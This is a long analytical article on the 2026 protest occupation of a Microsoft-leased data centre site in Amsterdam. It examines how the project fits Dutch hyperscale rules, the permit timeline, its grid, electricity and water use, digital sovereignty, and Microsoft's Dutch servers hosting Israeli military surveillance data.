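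The closest Dutch precedent is Zeewolde, a municipality east of Amsterdam where Meta wanted to build a hyperscale data centre. According to Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, opponents there organised a petition and put up posters, while allies in The Hague pressed the government over state-owned land that Meta needed. Days before the council voted in December 2021, 20 Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the public hall of the council building. The council approved the project, but within months the government had imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale developments and a local party opposed to the data centre had won a majority on the council.

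The Zeewolde case suggests that an occupation need not ruin a campaign's popularity. It is weaker evidence that occupying helps, because the petition, the land and the election each explain the outcome more obviously. Opponents there could also still influence decisions that had not yet been made. On the Plimsollweg, Pure DC already has its land and permits, and the next regular municipal elections are not until 2030, two years after the first phase is due to open.

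## What Microsoft, the developer and the city said

Responding to the occupation, a Microsoft spokesperson told AP that the company understood "that people feel strongly about the project" and respected their right to express their views peacefully. But it did not condone "actions that are unlawful or that put people's safety at risk", Corder and Naishadham reported. The short statement did not defend the data centre. Gore-Langton quotes it from NOS in slightly different words, probably because someone translated it into Dutch and back. AFP asked for comment and got no immediate reply, according to eNCA.

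Microsoft did not respond to the protesters' objections in its statement or say what it will run in the building, whether armies or immigration agencies could be among the customers, or how much electricity and water it expects to use. It had little reason to argue its case while people were climbing its landlord's crane, and its silence does not amount to an admission. However, the same AP report included Timmer's claim that the building would have no ordinary uses, which Microsoft could have rebutted by giving an example of one.

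Microsoft has been much more forthcoming in Middenmeer, where it is expanding its own campus. On 3 December 2025 it held an information evening there, with six stands where residents could ask about construction, traffic, sustainability and jobs. Microsoft writes that it "opted for openness from the start" of that expansion. Twelve days after the meeting, Pure DC announced that it had leased out the whole Amsterdam campus, without naming Microsoft as the tenant. The most likely reason for the difference is that Microsoft is the developer in Middenmeer and needs local cooperation for what it still wants to build, while in Amsterdam another company had already obtained the permits.

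### Who was responsible for the site

Pure DC was the developer and held the land, so it and its contractors were responsible for fencing and guarding the building site. This is inferred from the ownership arrangement, since press reports name neither a contractor nor a security firm. ANP reported that "the data centre" was filing a criminal complaint, in Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). The complaint would have to come from a company, probably Pure DC.

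During the occupation, Pure DC issued its own statement asking the people on the site "to leave safely and engage with us in dialogue about the development", according to Tom's Hardware, which cited Reuters. This was more conciliatory than Microsoft's response, and Pure DC is the better company to talk to about cooling, heat or construction. It would have little to discuss with Geef Tegengas, which does not want the building at all, but Fossielvrij NL, which wants companies to publish their energy and water use, could benefit from such a conversation.

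ServerNews, summarising the trade site Datacenter Dynamics, appears to attribute Microsoft's statement to Pure DC. This is probably a mistake in the summary, because the sentences about strong feelings, peaceful expression and unlawful acts are almost identical to what Microsoft told AP. ServerNews also reports that, according to Pure DC, the acid attack in the summer did not affect construction.

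### The case for building it

The argument for the data centre has to come from what the companies and their trade association have said on other occasions, and it begins with demand. The Firewall reports that Dutch data centres tripled their electricity use between 2017 and 2024, and that the Dutch Data Center Association expects it to double again by 2031, mainly because of large new buildings. If the association is counting from 2024, that means growth of about 10% a year, compared with about 17% a year in the earlier period. So the forecast is not extravagant, although it comes from an organisation whose members sell data centre space.

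Investors expect the growth to continue for decades. Corder and Naishadham report that the consultancy PwC projects $5.6 trillion of investment in data centres in Europe between 2026 and 2050, and $15.1 trillion in the United States. Supporters of building in Europe can reasonably point out that the continent would still be far behind the United States.

The lease is better evidence of demand than any forecast. Clifford Chance called it one of the largest of its kind in Europe in 2025, and Microsoft signed it before the data halls existed. A company would not normally commit to 78 MW without expecting to use most of it. This is a good reply to Schulze's argument that most Dutch capacity stands idle, because Microsoft evidently did not want spare space in other companies' buildings. The protesters do not deny that Microsoft wants the building, but they dispute that its intended use is worth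 the electricity, and the lease is not evidence on that question.

Pure DC also has an argument for building in Amsterdam in particular. In the company's announcement, its chief executive, Dawn Childs, said the project would provide "new low-latency, high-quality capacity". Latency is the delay between a request and the response, and it grows with distance. Low latency matters for video calls and many business systems. It matters much less for training an AI model, which can run for weeks without anyone waiting for an answer, so the strength of the argument depends on what Microsoft uses the building for. Pure DC says the halls will support "high density compute", or a lot of computing power in a small space. That would suit AI, but it does not show whether Microsoft will train models there or answer users' questions.

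### What Amsterdam would get

Residents who oppose data centres tend to see no local benefit in them. "There are zero benefits for the neighbourhood," Dylan Bakker of the group Stop Datacenter Zuidoost told NOS, according to DutchNews.nl. Bakker was talking about the Equinix campus, not the Plimsollweg, where the question of local benefit also arises.

Pure DC promises about 80 permanent jobs at the Plimsollweg, so "zero" would be too low for that site. The jobs would go to engineers, maintenance workers, guards and administrative staff, and the company says it will use local companies wherever possible. It also hopes to offer training and careers advice with schools and universities, and to support charities and conservation projects, as it does elsewhere. The announcement gives no budget or dates for these aims.

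Eighty jobs is not many for a project of this size, at about one job per megawatt of computing and more than €12 million of investment per job. The 1,000 or more jobs during development are worth having, but most will end when construction does. A fairer defence of the project would count the people who use Microsoft's services at work, as the company does when it mentions hospitals and schools. That benefit could be far larger than 80 jobs, but it would be spread across every place with customers, while the pressure on the electricity grid stays in Amsterdam.

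Waste heat could be a more local benefit. At full load the building would give off more than 90 MW of heat, and the new housing in the Houthavens is close by. Heat from data centres is usually too cool to warm homes directly, so someone would have to pay for heat pumps as well as pipes. Neither Pure DC's announcement nor its page about the site, Amsterdam Westpoort, mentions a plan to reuse the heat, and no figure exists for how many homes the building could heat.

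The project's water use looks less harmful than its opponents suggest. Timmer told AFP that the building would use "a ridiculous amount of water". In answer to questions from politicians, the province of North Holland said cooling would take 420 million litres a year, according to Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water*. That is a lot, but it is industrial water, and less than 40% of the volume of drinking water that the Equinix campus would need. Residents worried about taps running dry in a hot summer have much more reason to object to Equinix.

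Pure DC could have made this point itself, but its page about the site lists "WUE" as "N/A". WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. The province's figure implies a WUE of about 0.6 if the computers run at full capacity all year. The demonstrator who complained to EenVandaag that water figures were unavailable was wrong about the total, though it became available only after politicians asked questions.

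Microsoft (2025) offers more general reassurance in a fact sheet about its Dutch data centres. It says that part of the cooling water evaporates, that the rest usually goes back to the local treatment plant, and that it has invested in water infrastructure around the world. Microsoft also has a centre in Amsterdam that processes discarded servers, which helped it reuse or recycle 90.9% of such equipment in 2024. The servers on the Plimsollweg may eventually go there too. The centre benefits the environment, but it is already open and does not depend on the new building.

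### Digital sovereignty with an American tenant

The European Union wants to triple its data centre capacity. The usual argument is that Europe needs this for digital sovereignty, the ability to run its digital services under its own laws and without depending on foreign companies or governments. The Firewall questions whether digital sovereignty requires the expansion. When Pure DC announced the Amsterdam project, it promised "digital growth and energy resilience" and did not use the sovereignty argument.

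The argument has some merit even when the tenant is American. Dutch courts and regulators can reach servers in Amsterdam, but not in Virginia. Many European organisations already depend on Microsoft and could not leave quickly, so they may be better off if it stores their data nearby. American technology companies have warned that doing without their services would cost Europe €115 billion, according to a ServerNews headline. They have an incentive to give a high estimate, but replacing them would certainly be expensive. The building could also outlast the lease, and a European company might then rent it.

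Locating the data centre in Amsterdam does not give Europe control over its data or services. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft would also decide which services to run in Amsterdam and when to stop them, and Geef Tegengas complains about this dependence. The developer, Pure DC, would not give Europe control either, since it is British and has an American backer.

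Amsterdam's full grid further weakens the sovereignty argument, because the 99 MW that this campus has reserved is capacity that a European cloud company cannot have. Becker's point that Europe must build data centres to keep its sovereignty is a good argument for building some, but a poor one for letting this one entirely to Microsoft. During the lease, the project will probably do more to entrench Europe's dependence than to reduce it.

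### The city's position

Coverage of the occupation reported no public position from Amsterdam's executive (the mayor and aldermen) on the merits of the project. The mayor's ban on the occupation was a decision about public order. Anke Bakker, who attended the demonstration, sits on the city council, which is separate from the executive.

The plans to build the data centre belong to Pure DC and previously belonged to Tikehau Capital, so Gore-Langton overstated the city's role by writing that the activists were protesting against "the city's plans". The city did grant the building permit, however, and it is the only shareholder of the Port of Amsterdam, Pure DC's landlord.

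The city's decisions show its position more clearly than any statement. Amsterdam seems to want no more large data centres, while honouring earlier commitments and getting what it can in return. It temporarily halted new data centres in 2019, and its 2025 moratorium did not apply to this project, according to ServerNews. The moratorium did not apply to the Equinix campus either, but the city set extra conditions there, including that homes must be able to use the waste heat, DutchNews.nl reports. Pure DC has announced no comparable heat arrangement for the Plimsollweg.

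The strongest argument for letting the project go ahead is that it already has permits. Developers would hesitate to invest in homes, factories or wind farms too if they could not rely on permits. Dutch authorities generally need a specific legal ground to withdraw a valid permit, and they may have to compensate the holder. Critics reply that the project gets round the national ban on hyperscale data centres by counting as three smaller ones, but Pure DC may build as long as the permits stand.

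That argument is about fairness to the developer and does not make the data centre a good use of scarce electricity. Pure DC also knew about the restrictions. When it announced the project, the national ban was more than three years old and Amsterdam's latest moratorium was already in place. Childs called the city "one of Europe's most constrained markets for digital infrastructure" and presented the project as proof that Pure DC could find capacity there anyway. The limits on new data centres had probably made the existing permits more valuable, because few competitors could still get them.

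## Does the project get round the ban on very large data centres?

On 26 January 2026 NRC reported that Amsterdam was getting a hyperscale data centre for Microsoft despite the national ban. The province of North Holland had handled one 78 MW campus as three smaller data centres. The project would be legal without this split, because the towers cover too little ground for the ban to apply and their building permit predates the ban, though many critics have since treated the split as the trick that made it legal. Critics have a stronger argument when they say the campus strains the electricity grid as much as the data centres the government wanted to keep out.

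### The national rules

Hugo de Jonge, then minister for housing and planning, blocked new hyperscale data centres on 16 February 2022 while the government prepared a permanent rule. *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (Staatscourant, 2022), the interim ban, defines a hyperscale as a data centre of more than 10 hectares with an electrical capacity of 70 MW or more. Municipalities could not approve applications received after that date to build one. The ban covered the whole country except the municipalities of Het Hogeland, in Groningen, and Hollands Kroon, where Microsoft has its Middenmeer campus.

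An interim ban could last only nine months, so the government renewed it in November 2022 and again in August 2023 (Staatscourant, 2023). The permanent rule, *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (Staatsblad, 2023), took effect on 1 January 2024. It kept both limits but narrowed the exempt areas to the Eemshaven port and its surroundings and the Agriport A7 business park in Hollands Kroon. Municipalities must keep hyperscales out of their local plans everywhere else, but the rule does not affect what existing building permits allow.

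The ban applies only to data centres that exceed the area limit and also reach the power limit. The government wrote in its explanatory note that a data centre meeting only one of these tests falls outside the rule. The day after NRC's article, the ChristenUnie MP Grinwis questioned Mona Keijzer, then the housing minister, about it in the Tweede Kamer. Keijzer stressed the word "and" in her reply.

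The area test is less clear. The Dutch term in the permanent rule literally means "built floor area", which could be the ground a building covers or the total area of its storeys. The explanatory note makes clear that it means the ground covered. The government had assumed that hyperscales have one storey, and it acknowledged that taller ones would fit more power onto a smaller area and so escape the definition. It did not close this gap, which exempts the Plimsollweg towers.

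### The project as one data centre and as three

The three towers together cover 2.2 hectares and have a grid connection of 99 MW, according to Boekholt-O'Sullivan's answers to the Tweede Kamer. If the campus counts as one data centre, it is well over the power limit but covers less than a quarter of the area limit. If the towers count separately, each covers about 0.7 hectares and has 33 MW, which is below both limits. The minister called the split irrelevant because the campus is under the area limit either way.

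| Rule | One campus | Three data centres |
|---|---|---|
| National: more than 10 hectares and at least 70 MW | Not banned: area too small | Not banned: area and power too small |
| National, if "and" became "or" | Banned, unless the older permit protects it | Not banned |
| Amsterdam, 2025: more than 2,000 square metres of floor and more than 5 MVA | Banned, unless the application is old enough | Banned, unless the application is old enough |

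The project would still be under the area limit if the test measured total floor area, but by a much smaller margin. Pure DC lists 94,660 square metres of building (about 9.5 hectares), which is about 5,300 square metres below the limit.

The province was right that the ban did not apply, but it gave a poor reason. It first told members of its council that these were "three separate data centres", DutchNews reported. The towers stand on one plot and share a developer, a private substation and a tenant. Under the permanent rule, the areas of separate buildings count together if the buildings are in the same area and function as one whole. De Jonge had already written in 2022 that several smaller data centres at one location could form a single hyperscale. The province later said that the project could count as one, according to Techzine.

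Critics can also point to the wording of the first interim ban, which covered any "collection of buildings" that functioned as one data centre, without repeating the size limits. Read alone, that clause would have covered the three towers, but also any two linked server buildings, however small. De Jonge's explanation of the ban mentioned the limits, and four months later the draft of the permanent rule, in Staatscourant (2022), added size and energy use to the clause. A court would probably have rejected the literal reading, and in any case the towers already had their building permit.

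### The permits

The minister gave parliament a timeline of the permits, and the rules of the time fit around it as follows.

| Date | Decision or application |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2019 | Amsterdam's council puts data centres on hold for a year |
| 3 December 2019 | Application for a building permit for all three towers |
| 6 November 2020 | City grants the building permit |
| 1 December 2021 | Application for changes to the façade |
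| 16 February 2022 | National interim ban |
| 11 April 2022 | Application for environmental permits |
| 1 January 2024 | Permanent national rule |
| 12 June 2025 | Amsterdam's council adopts its moratorium |
| 15 July 2025 | Province grants the façade permit and three environmental permits, one per tower |

The project's November 2020 permit protected it from the national ban, which came 15 months later. DutchNews and Techzine, both following NRC, wrote that the project could go ahead because the plans dated from 2016, but plans alone would not have protected it.

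The timeline also weakens the idea that the developer designed the campus to avoid the ban. The city approved all three towers under a single building permit, before there was a national limit of 10 hectares. Separate permits for each tower appeared only in the environmental applications, two months after the interim ban. That timing looks suspicious, and the developer may have wanted extra protection against the ban. But the building permit already gave the project the protection it needed, and three permits would also make it easier to let or sell the towers separately.

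Amsterdam had more choice in 2020 than later references to existing rights suggest. The application arrived during the city's one-year hold, and the city granted it about four months after the hold ended. The towers also exceeded the zoning plan's height limit, so they needed an exception, which a city is normally free to refuse. Without it, the developer would have needed a lower design, which would have held less equipment or covered more ground.

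Kostić and Teunissen, members for the Partij voor de Dieren, asked whether the authorities could have taken the coming national ban into account for any of the permits. Boekholt-O'Sullivan replied that they could not, because the city had granted the permit well before the ban. That answer covers only the building permit. The province granted the environmental permits more than three years after the ban began. It probably still had little room to refuse them on planning grounds, since they deal with matters such as noise. But it did use them to get the applicant to give up using groundwater and to ensure that the data centre can supply its heat to a heating plant planned across the street. Pure DC did not mention this arrangement when it announced the project.

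An appeal against the environmental permits was still pending in April 2026. It is the most direct legal threat to the project, but it could succeed on grounds such as noise without settling whether the campus is a hyperscale data centre. The minister knew of no other way to change or withdraw the permits unless new legislation, such as an environmental law, applied to them.

### Amsterdam's moratorium

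Amsterdam's own rule is much stricter than the national one, and the project is exempt only because of the date of its application. The rule bans new data centres and extensions with more than 2,000 square metres of floor space and a connection of more than 5 MVA (megavolt-amperes, roughly equal to megawatts). Floor space on all storeys counts, so building upwards would not avoid the ban. Splitting the campus would not avoid it either, because each tower would still exceed both limits, with about 31,500 square metres and 33 MW.

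In December 2020, a month after granting the building permit, the council adopted a policy that let data centres grow by up to 67 MW a year in four parts of the city, including the port. The Plimsollweg connection would have used about a year and a half of that growth. On 8 November 2023 the council froze new applications, though the executive could still make exceptions for existing initiatives, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2023). Zita Pels, the alderman for sustainability, said in 2025 that data centres took too much space and energy, and the executive wanted no new ones until the end of 2035, Computable reported.

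The council adopted the ban on 12 June 2025 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025). In the policy text, Gemeente Amsterdam (2026) sums up the new approach as "no, unless". The main exception is for projects in the four permitted areas whose developers had applied, or had begun preliminary talks with the city, before 28 December 2023. The city justified the exception on grounds of legal certainty, meaning that applicants should be able to rely on the policy in force when they prepared their plans. The Plimsollweg project's building permit dates from 2020, years before the cut-off.

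In the summer of 2025, another alderman, Steven van Weyenberg, defended six new data centres, including this one, as "good governance", according to Techzine. Honouring a permit is good governance, but together the six would double the electricity use of the city's data centres. The council also adopted two motions, listed in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025), that asked for a data centre policy that took geopolitics into account and for data centres to give something back to the city.

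Microsoft told NRC that it was committed to "carefully integrating data centers into the environment" and to an open dialogue with local stakeholders. That statement does not address the complaint about the three permits. Pure DC does not appear to have responded to the complaint publicly.

### Does the project defeat the purpose of the ban?

Grinwis compared the project to tax avoidance, allowed by the letter of the law but contrary to its spirit. The comparison describes the effect well, but it is unfair to the developer if it implies that someone chose towers to escape a ban that did not yet exist. The government banned hyperscales mainly because they take up a lot of land and draw a lot of electricity where the grid is short of capacity. Building in towers saves land but does not reduce the demand for electricity.

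Keijzer told parliament that she did not know whether a low-rise version would have covered more than 10 hectares. That was a fair answer, because the available figures fall on both sides of the limit. In its explanatory note, the government equated 70 MW with 10 hectares of single-storey building, and at that ratio a 99 MW campus would need about 14 hectares. But Pure DC's total floor space would cover only 9.5 hectares if it were all on one level.

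The government also treated smaller data centres more leniently because, it wrote, data centres shared by several customers bring more economic value than those serving one large company. That reason does not apply here, because Microsoft has rented the whole campus. Grinwis complained that the developer had earlier presented it as a building for many providers.

Parliament has since tried to close the gap. On 12 February 2026, *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s.* (Grinwis, 2026) described the projects in Amsterdam and Lelystad as de facto hyperscale data centres and asked the government to tighten the criteria. Parliament adopted the motion, but Boekholt-O'Sullivan promised only to investigate whether extra policy was needed. In March, *Motie van de leden Zalinyan en Grinwis* (Zalinyan and Grinwis, 2026) proposed a national approach to data centres. On 9 November, three days after the occupation,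 *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed extending the existing moratorium to smaller data centres, or combinations of them.

Changing "and" to "or" would be the simplest fix. The government would also have to keep the clause about linked buildings, since otherwise a developer could avoid the ban by splitting a campus into parts of less than 70 MW. Neither step would stop the building on the Plimsollweg unless parliament also removed the protection for existing permits.

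Campaigners outside parliament have focused on who is behind the project. w.media reported in *Microsoft’s upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns* (2026) that Article 19 Europe, a free-expression group, and five other organisations had asked the city and province to clarify the project's ownership structure and governance. The city and province agreed to talk to the groups that had sent an earlier letter about the permits, but the minister saw no reason to do so herself.

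### How much electricity will it use?

The 78 MW for this campus leaves out cooling and other overheads, which should bring the total to 93.6 MW. The table converts both figures and the 99 MW grid connection into megawatt-hours (MWh) over a full year of 8,760 hours, and compares them with the 869,000 MWh that DutchNews gives for Amsterdam's households.

| Assumption | MWh a year | Compared with Amsterdam's households |
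|---|---|---|
| Computers only, 60% load | 410,000 | 47% |
| Computers and cooling, 60% load | 492,000 | 57% |
| Computers only, full load | 683,000 | 79% |
| Computers and cooling, full load | 820,000 | 94% |
| Full 99 MW connection, all year | 867,000 | Almost 100% |

The 60% rows are probably closer to normal use. Data centres contract more power than they need so that they can fill up gradually and cope with peaks, and Gemeente Amsterdam notes that their actual peak is always below the contracted amount. At 60%, the campus would use a little over half as much electricity as the city's households. The minister calculated that at the theoretical maximum it would use the output of 22 of the newest offshore wind turbines.

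Gore-Langton's comparison with the whole of Amsterdam greatly overstates the campus's electricity use. The Firewall reports that Microsoft's Middenmeer complex draws 134 MW on average and uses more than 1% of the country's electricity, so the Netherlands uses at most about 117 million MWh a year. Amsterdam has about a twentieth of the population. Even if it used only half its proportional share, because it has less heavy industry than some other parts of the country, it would use about 3 million MWh a year, more than three times the campus's maximum.

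The NRC article that Gore-Langton linked to almost certainly compared the campus with Haarlem, as both early summaries of the article did. Kostić also compared the campus with Haarlem in parliament the day after the article appeared, and with Haarlem's households in written questions two days later. Gore-Langton may have confused the NRC article with DutchNews' August article about the Equinix campus, which used Amsterdam for comparison.

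It is less clear whether NRC meant Haarlem's households or the whole city. The whole city is more plausible, because by the same rough method it would use around 500,000 MWh a year, close to the figure for computers and cooling at 60% load.

### What a full grid means for those waiting

Annual use matters for the climate and the number of wind turbines needed, but the waiting list for connections depends on how much power customers reserve. Cables and transformers have to cope with the busiest moment of the year, so a grid operator gives each large customer a contracted maximum and has to be able to deliver it. When the grid has no room for another contract, new customers wait, even if existing ones rarely use all that they have reserved. The 99 MW contract therefore has the same effect on the queue whether the computers run at 60% or at full load.

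In Amsterdam the shortage affects both the national high-voltage grid, which TenneT runs, and parts of Liander's local network. Firms on the waiting list may be unable to expand or to replace gas with electricity, and developers may finish homes that cannot be connected to the grid. According to Techzine, the city also expects that fifty schools and daycare centres cannot be built and another fifty cannot be renovated.

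If 99 MW were shared among the 30,000 homes that the shortage threatens to delay, each would get 3.3 kilowatts. That is probably more than a typical home adds to peak demand, since households do not all cook and wash at once, though electric heating would narrow the difference. The contract is therefore large enough on paper to matter for all of those homes, but only where local cables can carry the power.

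Location is less of an obstacle for Haven-Stad, a planned district of 40,000 to 70,000 homes in the same port area. In remarks published by the estate agents' association NVM, Fahid Minhas, director of the property developers' association Neprom, called it bitter that a hyperscale data centre was coming there of all places. He added that without Haven-Stad, the existing industry would need large power connections of its own, including for building naval ships. Data centre companies compete for the same power. Rick Pijpers, founder of a cooperative of Dutch data centres, told NRC that "everything is going to the Americans" and that little grid capacity remained for local companies.

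The date of the grid contract that keeps the Microsoft building out of this queue is not public, but the minister assumes the parties signed it around 2019, when the developer applied for the building permit. The energy regulator ACM did not introduce priority rules for the congested grid until April 2024. Those rules give priority to housing but not to commercial data centres, so the same request today would rank behind the homes. Asked when the authorities had decided to put an American hyperscale data centre ahead of housing, Boekholt-O'Sullivan answered that nobody had made that decision. The grid operator and its customer had signed a private contract that needed no government approval.

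Other data centres still want far more capacity than the grid can offer. In November 2026 the state secretary for economic affairs answered questions about a report that data centres accounted for a third of the power customers had requested, enough for 15 million households (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Dassen over het NOS-bericht*). The Netherlands has fewer households than that, so most of those requests will have to wait or fail. Equinix is already waiting in Zuidoost, where it will build one of its four towers first and start on the other three only in 2036, once TenneT can supply enough power.

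## Microsoft's Dutch data centres and the Israeli military

Protesters brought Palestinian flags to the Plimsollweg because the Israeli military had kept large amounts of data on Microsoft servers elsewhere in the Netherlands. The unfinished Amsterdam building held no data, so the protesters' case against it relies on predicting its use from what Microsoft had already hosted and how the company reacted when journalists found out.

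### The 2025 investigation

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers rent storage and computing power. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, whether or not it suspected them. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

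The project grew out of a meeting in late 2021 between Yossi Sariel, then the head of the unit, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* describes how Sariel won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The system began operating in 2022. Microsoft told the journalists that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians using its services.

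According to leaked Microsoft documents, the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists converted this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but did not count recordings. Dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and +972 Magazine acknowledged that it could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

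The evidence consisted of those documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents are the best evidence of how much data there was and which country it was stored in. The claims about what the army did with the recordings rest mostly on the interviews. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used them to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Outsiders cannot check either claim, and both could be true.

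After publication, the Israeli army said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, and never had been. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement seven weeks later.

### What Microsoft found and did

On 15 May 2025, almost three months before the investigation appeared, Microsoft (2025) stated that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. The Dutch storage was on Microsoft's own platform, so this limitation does not explain why Microsoft's review did not find it.

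On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit within the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, identify it as Unit 8200.

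The investigators read Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not open customers' content in such inquiries. Microsoft has confirmed that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands, but has not independently established what the files contained.

Unit 8200 probably kept its recordings despite the decision. They were apparently moved out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's September report, which appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Microsoft has cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

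Critics wanted Microsoft to go further. In Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), the organisation's Deborah Brown called the decision "an important first step" and urged the company to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected a proposal in December 2025 to assess Microsoft's human rights checks. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking the company to publish its findings.

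Microsoft ended the inquiry on 4 June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of sensitive projects and clearer guidance for staff. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. Microsoft also promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances from foreign governments. This promise probably reflects an internal problem, since Davies and Abraham report that the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left around the same time, though the summary does not mention this.

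More important for the Amsterdam protest, the summary states that Microsoft still provides the Israeli defence ministry with software, Azure cloud services and AI services, having cut off only particular uses. The summary also gives few details of what the investigators found, although Microsoft promised in August 2025 to share the factual findings with the public. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal groups was still demanding a full report, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

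### Questions in the Dutch parliament

Teunissen, one of the MPs who later asked about the Plimsollweg, sent the government questions six days after the investigation appeared. Economic affairs minister Karremans answered on 23 September 2025, in *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He could not tell whether the recordings were in Microsoft's data centre in Middenmeer, and Microsoft had told the government that it could not confirm this either. The government depended on Microsoft, the company under suspicion, for this information because data centre operators do not have to tell the Dutch authorities what type of data they store, and Karremans had no legal power to inspect it. Two days after his answers, Smith announced the evidence of storage in the Netherlands.

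Karremans also referred to the Digital Services Act, an EU law covering companies that host data. Under the act, governments may not force these companies to monitor everything their customers store, but a company that learns of illegal content must act promptly or risk liability. The law does little when a host chooses not to look at its customers' content and nobody else reports a problem. In this case, journalists reported the problem, using leaked documents.

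On 11 September 2025 Teunissen, Van Baarle and Dobbe, in *Motie van het lid Teunissen c.s*, asked for an independent investigation and for a halt to the Middenmeer expansion until that investigation was complete. They argued that the Netherlands risked complicity in genocide. Karremans rejected the idea of complicity, which in the cabinet's view requires one state to assist another state's unlawful act. In December Microsoft was still presenting its expansion plans to residents. According to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, Caspar Veldkamp had promised as foreign minister to look into the role of Dutch data storage, but neither he nor his successors did so.

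### Complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands

Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads enforcement of EU privacy law against it. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent the commission internal Microsoft files and alleged that Microsoft's Irish business had facilitated the mass processing of illegal surveillance data on Palestinians, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports that the commission confirmed it was assessing the complaint.

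The complaint also cites employees who alleged that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). If the employees are right, this is more serious than storing the recordings. But cloud customers can normally move their own data when they like, so the fact that the recordings were moved in August is not in itself evidence of a cover-up.

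On 7 December 2026, a month after the occupation, two campaign groups made the first request to the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The Rights Forum and Ekō asked it to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app. Palestinians must use the app to request permits to work, pray, get medical care or visit family, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Permit holders must send a selfie with their location to confirm they have returned to the West Bank.

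The groups relied on technical logs from a Microsoft whistleblower. Nimrod Adam of Amnesty's Security Lab examined the logs and found that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands consistently handled important functions of the app, Joop reports. A technical review also found that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, though the groups did not present such tracking as proven. Microsoft told Anadolu it would answer regulators' questions and that it does not monitor what customers run, "for data protection reasons". The Israeli unit that operates the app said it complied with national privacy rules.

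Neither regulator has announced a ruling against Microsoft. In early December 2026, the Irish regulator was still waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about parts of Al Munasseq in Irish data centres. Even so, the logs are the best public evidence that the Israeli military kept using Microsoft's Dutch servers after the 2025 decision. The occupiers could not have cited the Dutch complaint, but it supports their general claim about Microsoft.

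### Could the Amsterdam building hold such data?

Kostić and Teunissen asked the government whether it could rule out the Israeli military using the Plimsollweg building in the same way. The housing minister, Boekholt-O’Sullivan (2026), replied that the building did not exist yet, that she had no information about what Microsoft planned to store there, and that Microsoft had no duty to tell her. But she considered such use "not plausible" for the time being because Microsoft had stopped the service involved.

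The minister's conclusion is reasonable for the archive of phone calls. Microsoft would take a huge risk by hosting it again, and Unit 8200 has good reasons to avoid the Netherlands. Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that European laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Dutch were preparing such a law. But she relied entirely on Microsoft's word, and the company's previous assurance, in May 2025, lasted only until September. The service Microsoft stopped was only part of what it sells to the Israeli defence ministry.

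Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians and uses of its cloud and AI that harm people, but do not bar armies as customers. The Israeli army could keep personnel files or translation software in Amsterdam without breaking any rule that Microsoft has published. The terms and the new checks offer some reassurance to people who object only to mass surveillance, but they do not address objections to providing that army with any service.

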